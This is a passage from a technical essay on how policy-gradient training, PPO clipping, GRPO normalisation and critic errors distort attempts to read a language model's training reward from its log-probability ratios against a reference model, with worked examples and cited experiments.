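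The same thing happens between prompts, where the reward read from the policy can have the wrong sign. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and one weight θ controls how much the model flatters the user on both. On prompt 1, the reference flatters half the time, and the reward is 1 for flattery and 0 for frankness. On prompt 2, the reference flatters 1% of the time, and the rewards are reversed. The log-ratio of a flattering reply minus that of a frank one equals θ on both prompts, although the true reward gaps are 1 and −1.

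The regression has to choose one slope for both prompts. It weights each prompt by p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of flattery. This weight starts at 0.25 for prompt 1 and about 0.01 for prompt 2, so the first slope is 0.92, close to what prompt 1 alone would give. As θ grows, the model becomes more decided on prompt 1 and less decided on prompt 2, until the two weights are equal and training stops moving. With very small steps, the run looks like this:

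| Total step c | Log-ratio gap on both prompts | Reward gap read on both prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.23 |

An investigator who examined prompt 2 at any stage would conclude that the reward favoured flattery there. Even after dividing by c, the size of the reading also depends on when training stopped, which never happens with a tabular policy and exact steps.

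How often each prompt appears also affects the result. In a tabular policy the natural gradient cancels this frequency, but the update to a shared weight is a compromise between prompts that favors the common ones. If prompt 2 were a hundred times as common as prompt 1, the first slope would be about −0.6, and the reward read from the policy would have the wrong sign on prompt 1 instead.

A good fit on average can hide a large error on a rare response, as with the regression losses described earlier. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* calls the fit's error on responses from a different policy the *transfer error*, and bounds it crudely by the average error times the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a projection that would suit an auditor better, because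 it minimises the largest error over all states and actions.

### When the features change during training

In a neural network, the score g(x,y) is still the gradient of log π(y|x), but it depends on all the current weights. For a small step, the natural gradient still solves the same regression. In Müller and colleagues' geometric description, the network moves the policy in the direction closest to that of exact training that its parameters allow. If the parameters allow every direction, the policy follows the exact path.

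A large network may be able to fit the advantage of each response it trains on almost independently of the others. A model with billions of parameters could fit the advantages of a million sampled responses perfectly if no response's score vector were a linear combination of the others. But there are vastly more possible responses than parameters, so the network cannot fit arbitrary advantages for all of them.

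Write g_t for the scores at step t. For small steps,

log π_T(y|x) − log π_0(y|x) ≈ η [w_0·g_0(x,y) + w_1·g_1(x,y) + … + w_{T−1}·g_{T−1}(x,y)]

With fixed features, we could add up the weights from all the steps and get one linear function of φ. Here each step's weights multiply a different set of scores, so the sum needn't be a fit to the reward on any single set of features.

Responses A and B started with identical features. Suppose the network learns to tell them apart after a total step of 1, and every fit is perfect from then on. At a total step of 2, A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 1, all of it from the second half of the run. Dividing by c gives a reward gap of 0.5 instead of 1. Relative to C, the estimated rewards are 0.875 for A and 0.375 for B. The second half of the run adds the correct amounts but does not correct the errors from the first half. A KL penalty would gradually correct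 them, because it acts on the policy's actual log-ratio.

A distinction that the network learned late looks like a small difference in reward, so an investigator would need to know when the network learned each distinction as well as which ones it can make when training stops.

### Ordinary gradients smooth the reward

Most developers use ordinary gradients, which don't solve the regression. One step with learning rate α adds α E[g A] to the parameters. To first order, this changes the log-probability of a response y to a prompt x by

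α E_{x′} [ Σ_{y′} π(y′|x′) A(x′,y′) K(x,y; x′,y′) ], where K(x,y; x′,y′) = g(x,y)·g(x′,y′)

The outer average is over training prompts x′. Each sampled response y′ raises or lowers the probability of y according to the advantage of y′ multiplied by K, the similarity between the gradients for y and y′. These similarities form the *empirical neural tangent kernel*. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives the token-level version and finds that the neglected terms are of the order of the squared length of the parameter update.

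A small example shows how this smooths the reward. The policy gives each of two responses half the time. Their rewards are 1 and 0, so their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. The gradients are scaled so that the first response's score has length 1, and the second response's score is its negative because scores average to zero. The policy almost never samples a third response to the same prompt, whose score has an inner product of 0.6 with the first response's.

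| Response | Own reward | Change in log-probability | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.5α | 1 |
| Second | 0 | −0.5α | 0 |
| Unsampled | any | +0.3α | 0.8 |

The last column uses a scale set from the two sampled responses. The inferred reward for the unsampled response is 0.8 whatever its actual reward is, because its actual reward never entered the calculation. As we saw earlier, REINFORCE on a tabular policy barely changes the probability of a rare response. With shared parameters, that probability can change a lot, but nearly all of the change comes from updates on common responses.

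The natural gradient would correct for much of this overlap among the sampled responses, since the regression accounts for how similar their scores are. It can't recover the missing reward of the unsampled response, so a reward read from the policy for that response would be an extrapolation under either method.

The formula also doesn't separate prompts, so training on a cooking question changes the answers to a tax question whenever the gradients overlap. A constant shift for all answers to the tax question would do no harm, because the investigator compares answers to the same prompt. But if the cooking answers resemble one tax answer more than another, the shifts differ, and that difference looks like a reward on the tax question.

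### What researchers have measured

Leakage doesn't always make the recovered reward misleading. *BPPO* (2026) measured gradient similarity during GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths problems, with 16 sampled solutions to each problem. Two solutions to the same problem that were both correct or both incorrect had much more similar gradients than solutions to different problems. Gradients were less similar when one solution was correct and the other incorrect. Smoothing in this model would therefore mostly mix solutions that earned the same reward, leaving the gap between right and wrong fairly clear. The measurement used only the largest 10 to 100,000 entries of each gradient, so it is a rough guide to the full inner products. Leakage might also distort a reward with many levels more than one that is only right or wrong.

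*TraPO* (2025) similarly assumes that, across different questions, the gradients of correct answers align with one another and are nearly orthogonal to those of incorrect answers. If so, training on one maths problem would raise the probability of correct answers to another, and the reading would have the right sign even on a problem outside the training set.

Tomihari's analysis points to a less helpful kind of leakage. A language model's last layer turns a feature vector summarising the text so far into a score for each possible next token. One part of the kernel depends only on how similar the feature vectors of two contexts are. If their inner product is not negative, rewarding a token in one context makes this part of the update boost the same token most in the other, whatever the two texts are about. Feature vectors from different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in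 Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction. The lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, respectively.

Suppose good answers to cooking questions tend to begin with "Certainly". This mechanism would make "Certainly" more probable on tax questions too, and an investigator could mistake the change for a reward for polite tax advice. The other part of the kernel, which comes from changes to the features, can distinguish contexts better and may offset the effect.

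Tomihari also found that the distribution of the first token grew steadily more concentrated as GRPO trained the Pythia model, and attributed this partly to the similar feature vectors. If training favours tokens that were already likely, part of every log-ratio reflects the reference's probabilities. We can't infer how large that part is from the concentration alone, because an exact tilt would also make the policy more concentrated, eventually on high-reward responses.

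To undo the smoothing, an investigator would need to measure the kernel. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes that computing the full kernel is infeasible for a model with 7 billion parameters, because it requires matrices with a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every parameter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one such matrix has 700 trillion entries. Finding the similarity between two particular responses takes much less computation, since it needs only one gradient for each. But undoing the smoothing would also require the responses sampled during training and the similarities at each stage of the run.

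There is some evidence that the similarities don't change much. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one training example on other inputs stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues followed the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of reasoning texts through training with program-checked rewards. In all 13 setups, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, a straight line against the number of training steps explained more than 70% of the variation in most tokens' log-probabilities and in most model weights.

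Wang and colleagues also prove that if the model stays near its starting point, the GRPO gradient keeps pointing in roughly the same direction as the initial average gradient of successful responses. The log-ratio of any response is then approximately proportional to the inner product of its own initial gradient with that average. The reading would then be a single smoothed reward rather than a mixture of many, though the approximation gets worse as the model moves away from its starting point.

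The straight lines are not evidence that the reading is correct, because a smoothed reward and a true one can both produce steady growth. Under exact training, the gaps between the log-ratios of whole responses also grow in proportion to the total step.

### Implicit reward models and unfamiliar wording

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well log-ratios extend to responses outside the training data. They compared two kinds of reward model. An *implicit* reward model scores a response by β times its log-ratio, which is how an investigator would score it. An *explicit* one applies a trained linear function to the language model's internal representation of the whole response. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with the same loss. They then measured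 the fraction of new pairs each model ranked correctly, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

The prompts in a controlled experiment asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. They trained four language models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested them on the original responses and paraphrases.

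| Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses, training prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Original responses, new prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrases, training prompts | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrases, new prompts | 1 | 0.019 |

The implicit models ranked agreement above disagreement on every new prompt when the wording stayed the same. When the wording changed, they almost always ranked disagreement higher. An auditor who tested with paraphrases would have concluded that training rewarded disagreement, when it had rewarded agreement.

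A simplified case explains part of this. Suppose the internal representations are frozen and every training response is a single token. The loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities. The normalising constant cancels in that difference, so each update changes only the last-layer weights of the two tokens in the pair. The difference in log-probability between two tokens that never appear in training therefore stays the same during training. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model's accuracy on such tokens is exactly 0.5 at every step, however good the representations are. The explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations of good and bad responses are well separated.

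Longer responses can do worse than 0.5 because training on one token can lower the probability of another with the same meaning. With frozen representations, the effect of a preferred token on a token elsewhere is the similarity of their contexts times a coefficient. Suppose "yes" and "sure" each have a probability of 0.4 in both contexts, and the rest is spread thinly over many other tokens. If "yes" appears in the preferred response, the coefficient is about +0.52 for "yes" and −0.48 for "sure". In similar contexts, training therefore raises the probability of "yes" and lowers that of "sure", because the two words compete for the same position. The rejected response instead raises the probability of its tokens' synonyms, and the two effects together can reverse the ranking of paraphrases.

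The failure was milder with larger and more varied training data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback (general chat preferences) or RewardMATH (maths solutions). The table gives average accuracy. "New wording" means paraphrases and translations of the chat test responses, or a different set of maths solutions. "New subject" means maths and code for the chat-trained models, and chat and code for the maths-trained ones.

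| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of data | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | New wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | New subject | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Maths | Same kind of data | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Maths | New wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Maths | New subject | 0.505 | 0.517 |

After training on maths, the implicit models ranked 97% of held-out pairs correctly but did little better than guessing on maths solutions from another source. They did worse than the explicit models in some comparisons, but the chat-trained ones did better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

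Another of their experiments suggests that log-ratios can generalize well to responses the policy would almost never give. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to prefer lists of vertices that form a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every vertex of a network once and returns to the start. On new networks, the implicit model picked the correct list 99.3% of the time, but the same model never produced a correct route when asked to write one. A log-ratio can favor the correct response as long as its probability rises relative to that of the incorrect one, even if both remain tiny. The right and wrong lists used the same kinds of tokens, so the experiment did not test the model on new wording.

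Direct preference optimisation can also produce misleading readings for unrated responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how the method tends to push the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response towards zero. Other responses must gain the lost probability, so some have positive log-ratios while the preferred response has a negative one. An investigator would read those responses as better than the preferred one, even if nobody had rated them. Research surveyed in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that pairs of similar responses contribute most to the problem, though studies measure similarity in different ways.

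All of these models learned from fixed pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning instead scores the policy's own samples, which should make the reading more reliable. If "yes" and "sure" are both common and earn the same reward, the policy will sample both, and training will raise the probability of each separately. Preference training on a pair that contains only "yes" provides no such correction for "sure". The near-zero accuracy on paraphrases therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often the reading fails after reinforcement learning.

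The correction doesn't extend to wordings that the policy rarely samples. If the auditor tests for flattery with hand-written replies phrased unlike the model's, the comparison may depend more on which words the two replies share with the sampled responses than on how the reward function would have scored them. Replies sampled from the model during training would avoid this problem, because their rewards contributed to the updates.

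## What does PPO's clipping do to the log-ratio?

PPO's clipping stops pushing a response's probability up or down once it has changed by a set proportion since the last batch. When responses reach that limit, the log-ratio shows whether each reward was above or below average, but very little about how far. Clipping does no harm if the target change in each round is small enough. In language models it typically affects under 1% of tokens, so ordinary gradients probably distort the reward estimate more. Some models also change systematically when the reward is random, and researchers disagree about whether clipping is the cause.

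### The clipped objective

PPO draws a batch of responses from the current policy π_t and takes several gradient steps before drawing new ones. As the policy π moves during this round, the *probability ratio* of a response is ρ(y) = π(y)/π_t(y). Its logarithm is the response's log-ratio for that round alone. PPO maximises the average, over responses from π_t, of

min{ ρ(y) A(y), clip(ρ(y), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A(y) }

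Here A(y) is the advantage under π_t, and the clip function moves any ratio outside the interval to the nearest end of it. A common choice for ε is 0.2. GRPO uses the same rule. Taking the minimum makes the rule one-sided:

| Advantage | Ratio | Push from this response |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 1 + ε | Up |
| Positive | Above 1 + ε | None |
| Negative | Above 1 − ε | Down |
| Negative | Below 1 − ε | None |

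If a response has a positive advantage but its ratio has fallen to 0.5, the gradient still pushes the ratio up, because clipping removes the gradient only once the ratio has passed the clip limit in the direction the advantage favours.

At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing and the step is the same as REINFORCE's. A developer who takes one step per batch never clips. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, split each batch of 1,024 responses into eight parts and took one step on each part. In a run like this, each response contributes to only one step, so when clipping drops a response, it does so because steps on other responses moved its ratio.

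Clipping also doesn't keep the ratio inside the interval. In the earlier example, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.01, 0.70 and 0.29 and rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. With exact gradients, ε = 0.2 and a learning rate of 1, C passes its lower limit after one step, and clipping removes its gradient term. B's term stays active for another six steps, and C keeps falling because the probabilities must sum to one. C ends at 52% of its starting probability, well below its limit of 80%. A also falls, to about 80% of its starting probability, despite having the highest reward. A would need roughly 80 more steps to reach its upper limit, and it would then have the same log-ratio as B.

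*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that other samples can push a ratio further out after it has passed the clipping limit, and reports ratios above 4. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022), training a simulated four-legged robot with ε = 0.1 produced ratios as high as 4.5 and as low as 0.007. The logs of these ratios are about 16 and 47 times as far from zero as the logs of the corresponding limits, 1.1 and 0.9. These results show that ε does not bound the log-ratio, but they are the most extreme samples from a robot-control task and are weak evidence about a typical token in a language model.

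### What happens to the size of the reward

With ε = 0.2, a response's own term in the PPO objective stops raising its log-ratio at log 1.2 = 0.18 and stops lowering it at log 0.8 = −0.22. Suppose four answers each start with a probability of 25% and have rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the first two answers have positive advantages and the last two have negative ones. For all four terms to stop, the first two answers must each reach at least 30% and the last two must each fall to 20% or less. The smallest change that does this gives probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%.

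An investigator would read rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 from that policy. Rewards of 0.6, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4 have the same signs relative to their average, so clipped updates on them would end at the same probabilities. The exact step would have kept the gaps between log-ratios proportional to the gaps between rewards.

If every round ran to its limits and no response went past them, the log-ratio after many rounds would be a count of signs:

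0.18 × (rounds with a positive advantage) − 0.22 × (rounds with a negative advantage)

The average reward rises during training, so a response can start above the average and end up below it. Suppose two responses have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. Their log-ratios rise together while the policy's average is below 0.8, separate by about 0.41 per round while it is between 0.8 and 0.9, and fall together after it passes 0.9. The final gap therefore depends on how many rounds the average spent between the two rewards. If training slowed down in that range, a small difference in reward would look large in the log-ratios.

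When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, all correct answers to a prompt have the same advantage, so clipping loses less information about the reward than it does with graded scores from a reward model.

Real training is usually far from this extreme. For language models, PPO and GRPO apply the limit to each token separately. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the response's log-ratio rises by about 1 without any token coming near its limit. Chen and colleagues report that clipping usually affects less than 1% of tokens in GRPO training. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share never exceeded 0.2% and averaged about 0.1%, or about four tokens in a 4,000-token response, so most of a response's log-ratio comes from unclipped tokens.

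The few affected tokens are probably not typical. *BandPO* (2026) points out that a fixed ratio limit lets a token's probability rise only in proportion to its starting value. With ε = 0.2, training stops pushing a 1% token up once it reaches 1.2%, while a 50% token can reach 60%. A token that starts above 83% can never reach its upper limit, which is over 100%. *BandPO* concludes that clipping cuts off good but unlikely tokens too early.

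The clipping limit is the same for every ratio, and therefore for every log-ratio, so it doesn't by itself favour common tokens in the reading. But it mainly restricts rare tokens with good rewards, because a shared-parameter update can easily multiply a rare token's probability, while a token already at 95% can gain at most about 5%. Those rare tokens may include the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

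### Clipping as a classifier

Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, explain the loss of magnitude by rewriting the objective. Its gradient is the same, with the sign reversed, as that of

|A(y)| × max{0, ε − sign(A(y)) × (ρ(y) − 1)}

This is a weighted *hinge loss*, a standard way to train a two-class classifier. The sign of the advantage is the class, and ε is the margin by which the ratio must be on the correct side of 1. The size of the advantage determines how much each response counts while its gradient is nonzero, but doesn't affect the ratio at which the gradient becomes zero.

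Knowing the sign of each action's advantage is enough to raise the reward. *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, begins with a lemma that if no action's probability moves against the sign of its advantage, the expected reward doesn't fall in any state, however large or small the moves are. A training method can therefore discard the magnitudes that an investigator needs and still improve the policy.

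The 2023 version also gives a formula for the new policy. It analyses a variant of PPO that takes K small mirror-descent steps of size η on the clipped objective in each round, working directly on the probabilities. The steps aren't weighted by probability as REINFORCE's are. At the end of the round,

log π_{t+1}(a|s) = log π_t(a|s) + C_t(s,a) A_t(s,a) + constant

where the constant depends only on the state. The exact update has one common η in place of C_t(s,a). Each inner step adds η A_t(s,a) if the action still has a push and nothing otherwise, so C_t(s,a) is η times the number of steps before clipping took effect, plus any later steps at which the push returned. It lies between η and Kη.

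For the four answers above, with η = 0.1 and K = 10, the round looks like this:

| Reward | Advantage | Steps with a push | C_t | C_t × advantage | Same, without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 6 | 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The multiplier is smallest for the best answer because that answer reached its limit first. Two answers on the same side of the average can even swap order, since each overshoots its limit by a different amount on its last step.

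An investigator who knew C_t for every response and every round could undo the distortion, but the final policy and the reference don't contain that information.

Huang, Hsieh and colleagues prove that with a tabular policy and exact advantages, PPO with clipping converges to the highest possible expected reward in every state. With a wide two-layer network, the best policy from T rounds falls short of that by order 1/√T, and ε changes only the constant in front. These results are about the reward the policy earns. The proof for networks needs C_t to stay between two bounds common to all actions, and these bounds can differ by a factor of K. With K = 10, the theorem would still hold if one response's advantage counted ten times as much as another's, so it does not support reading rewards from a run that stopped early.

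We also can't tell from good performance how much of the magnitude is left after clipping. In tests on simple video games and control tasks, variants of the hinge loss that replaced the ratio with other measures of change, such as the difference in log-probability, performed about equally well, although each would stop pushing the log-ratio at a different point.

### When clipping is harmless

Clipping leaves the exact step intact if the exact step never reaches the limits. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, whose theory of REINFORCE came up earlier, give the condition for a simplified algorithm called PPO-Lite. It adds a KL penalty toward the current policy, so that each round maximises

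E[min{ρ(y) r(y), clip(ρ(y)) r(y)}] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t)

with responses y drawn from π_t. Without the clip function, the solution is the exact tilt, whose ratios are exp(η r(y))/Z. If all rewards lie between −R and R, both the numerator and Z lie between e^(−ηR) and e^(ηR). The ratios of the tilt therefore lie between

e^(−2ηR) and e^(2ηR)

Suppose the clipping interval contains this whole range. The clipped objective takes a minimum, so it never exceeds the unclipped one, and the two are equal at the tilt. The tilt maximizes the unclipped objective, so it also maximizes the clipped one.

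For ε = 0.2, the upper limit requires 2ηR ≤ log 1.2, so ηR can be at most about 0.09. The lower limit is slightly less strict. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the tilt's ratios lie between e^(−η) and e^η, and η can be as large as 0.18. A run with a total step of 5 would then need at least 28 rounds.

The guarantee for PPO-Lite sets η to 1/R, which calls for a clipping interval from about 0.14 to 7.4. Using that penalty with the usual ε of 0.2 could clip much of the intended change. Huang, Jiang and colleagues recommend pairing a stronger penalty with a narrower interval.

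The KL penalty is essential here. Without it, nothing in the objective set a step size, and only ε stopped the pushes on the four answers at 30% and 20%. The condition also applies only to the solution of each round, which rare responses may not reach in a few gradient steps. The benefit of clipping in this analysis is statistical. It limits how much any one sampled response can contribute, so the number of samples needed doesn't depend on how large the ratios become.

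### Training on coin tosses

In the cases so far, clipping has only removed information about a reward, but experiments with random rewards test whether it can also add a preference absent from the reward. If a coin toss decides whether each response gets a reward of 1 or 0, all responses have the same expected reward. Exact training on the expected reward would leave the policy unchanged, and training on samples should produce only noise.

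Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way with GRPO. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training on correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Coins that came up 1 with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 also improved accuracy. Most Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training cutoff, uninformative rewards gave the Qwen maths models small gains or none.

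Their explanation is a *clipping bias*. While a token's ratio is inside the interval, the random upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Above 1 + ε, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, so the average push is down. Below 1 − ε, the average push is up. Clipping therefore pulls each token back toward its probability under π_t, but it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at 85% would have to pass 102% to be pulled down, so clipping can only pull it up. A token that starts at 2% is pulled down once it passes 2.4%. Shao and colleagues argue that this gradually favours what the model already tended to do.

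Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code, and those answers were correct much more often than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Without clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens stayed roughly constant instead of rising, and accuracy did not reliably improve, though some runs improved by chance. The first version of the paper treated clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism open, but the revised abstract of February 2026 presents clipping as the explanation.

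Oertell, Zhan and colleagues dispute how reliable the gains are. They trained the same kind of model on random rewards with four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat with REBEL and with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that compares each reward with the average of the other samples' rewards. With PPO and GRPO, accuracy could rise or fall substantially, and GRPO improved the model under one random seed and harmed it under another. They also tested GRPO and REINFORCE without a language model, on a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted toward the option that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. This supports the idea that the algorithm itself introduces a bias, but GRPO also rescales advantages within each group of samples, so clipping may not be the only cause.

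Chen and colleagues reached a different result by switching clipping on and off in a setup close to the original one.

| Source | Model | Clipping | Result under random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | On | Gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500 |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Off | No reliable gain; varies by run |
| Oertell and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | On | Up or down, depending on the seed |
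| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | On | Accuracy can decline |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Off | Accuracy often improves |
| Chen and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Off | 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapse |

They conclude that clipping gives the model no useful learning signal. They also calculate that in their setup clipping changes the objective by an amount at least 17 times smaller than the objective's unclipped part. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment because, under random rewards, the unclipped part averages out, while a bias that always pointed the same way would add up. A bias 17 times smaller than the noise could match the noise's accumulated effect after about 300 updates. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence because clipping bias could not have helped them.

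Chen and colleagues suggest instead that strong models benefit from random rewards because these rewards harmfully mislabel fewer of their answers. But the expected damage in their formula equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given to the right answers, so random rewards give right answers no advantage on average. The formula can account for steadier training in stronger models, but not for an improvement.

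A third explanation is that the model had memorised the test. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), clipping favours tokens that are already likely, and on MATH-500 these include answers from the training data. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated ten-step arithmetic problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also improved in Chen and colleagues' runs, but they say that its base and teacher models had seen MATH-500 too, so that result doesn't settle whether memorisation explains the gains. As of October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

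### What an investigator would read

Whatever the cause, an investigator is left with a log-ratio full of apparent preferences that nobody rewarded. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, the share of answers with Python rises from 65% to 95.6%. This multiplies the odds of using Python by about 12, a gap of about 2.5 on the log scale. From that gap, an investigator would infer a strong reward for writing code.

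They would also infer that training had rewarded correct answers. With the coin-toss reward, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 70.8%, which increases the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.9. Training on the true reward increases them by about 1.3. On this test, the coin toss would therefore look much like a somewhat weaker version of the true reward, though these figures pool all the problems and the gap on any one problem could be quite different.

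Clipping also affects *entropy*, the average of −log π(y), which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses. Chen and colleagues found that in random-reward runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. They prove that clipping adds a term that lowers entropy, which comes from responses that were rewarded by chance and whose probability would otherwise have risen past the clipping limit. Without clipping, whether entropy rises or falls depends on the starting policy. With two possible answers, small random updates lower the expected entropy if the more likely answer has a probability below about 82%, and raise it above that.

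A fall in entropy can make the log-ratio look like a reward for responses that were already likely under the reference. As a simple model, suppose training raises every reference probability to the power 1.1 and rescales. The log-ratio is then 0.1 × log π_0(y) plus a constant, so an answer with a reference probability of 10% would get a log-ratio 0.46 higher than one with a probability of 0.1%. The effect can be much larger for long responses, whose log-probabilities often differ by dozens. A difference of 50 would produce a log-ratio gap of 5, the same as a reward gap of 1 would produce after exact steps totaling 5. A rise in entropy would instead favor responses that were unlikely under the reference, so turning clipping off wouldn't necessarily remove the problem.

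A correction for these false preferences that is measured on one set of prompts may be wrong for another, because random rewards can change the same model differently depending on the training prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math improved under random rewards when the training prompts were narrowly mathematical. When the prompts came from WildChat, a broad collection, the model hardly improved on MATH and got worse on AMC, a maths competition.

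## What do errors in the estimated advantage do?

An error in the estimated advantage distorts the log-ratio only if it depends on which token the policy chooses. In PPO, the critic's error only adds noise when the parameter λ is 1, but when λ is lower it also adds a bias, which can grow with the length of the response. GRPO has no critic, but it divides rewards by their spread within each group of samples, so the scale differs between prompts. It also divides by response length, so equally good answers of different lengths get different log-ratios.

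The calculations below assume a tabular policy, small natural-gradient steps, no discounting, no clipping and a reward at the end of the response. Under these assumptions, and with exact advantages, the log-ratio of a whole response would grow in proportion to its reward.

### From a critic to an advantage

A critic reads a prompt and a partly written response and predicts the reward that the policy will go on to earn. Write V̂(s) for its prediction in state s and V(s) for the true value. The *residual* of a token is the change in the prediction when the policy writes that token:

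δ_i = V̂(s_{i+1}) − V̂(s_i), and δ_n = r(y) − V̂(s_n) for the last token

*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* named and analysed, adds up the residuals from a token onward and gives later ones less weight:

Â_i = δ_i + λ δ_{i+1} + λ² δ_{i+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate is the change in the critic's prediction. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave r(y) − V̂(s_i), the actual reward minus the prediction before the token. A low λ gives steadier estimates because it relies on the critic. A high λ relies on the reward of one sampled response, which may depend heavily on later tokens.

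In the earlier two-token example, the second token earns a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability after A, and the reward is always 0.6 after B. Suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.55 for the prompt and 0.6 after B, but predicts 0.8 instead of the true value of 0.5 after A.

| Response | δ_1 | δ_2 | First token, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
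| A, then 0 | 0.25 | −0.80 | 0.25 | −0.51 | −0.55 |
| B, then 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The true advantages are −0.05 for A and 0.05 for B. At λ = 1, the estimates for the two A responses average −0.05, the true value. At λ = 0, the estimate for A is 0.25, so training would favour A, the wrong first token. At λ = 0.95, the average for A is −0.035, which is close to the true value because the reward arrives only one token later.

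### Errors that cancel

If the estimate for every token in state s is too high by the same amount b(s), the update multiplies each token's probability in that state by the same extra factor, exp(η b(s)), which the softmax divides out. An error of any size in the critic's value for the current state therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* proves the corresponding result for the ordinary policy gradient. Subtracting any function of the states and actions before a token leaves the average gradient unchanged. At λ = 1, the critic enters the estimate only through V̂(s_i), which is such a function.

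The error still adds noise when training uses a limited number of samples. Suppose every response a model gives to some prompt earns a reward of 1, but the critic predicts 0.3. Each response has a true advantage of 0 but an estimated advantage of 0.7, so training makes the sampled responses more likely and the others less likely. The next batch contains different responses, so these changes cancel on average, but a short run can end before they do.

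### Errors that survive

To find what remains when λ is below 1, we define e(s) as the average GAE estimate in state s over all the ways the current policy might continue. True advantages average to zero in every state, so e(s) is zero for a perfect critic. We also define e as zero once the response is complete.

After a particular token in state s_i, the average estimate is δ_i + λ e(s_{i+1}), because the remaining terms of the sum are λ times the GAE estimate in the next state. The softmax then subtracts the state's own average. To first order, one step changes the token's log-probability by

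η [δ_i + λ e(s_{i+1}) − e(s_i)]

Now add this up over the tokens of a response. The residuals sum to r(y) − V̂(x). Each e(s_i) after the prompt appears once with a factor of λ and once with a factor of −1. Per unit of total step, the log-ratio of the response therefore grows by

r(y) − [V̂(x) + e(x)] − (1 − λ) [e(s_2) + e(s_3) + … + e(s_n)]

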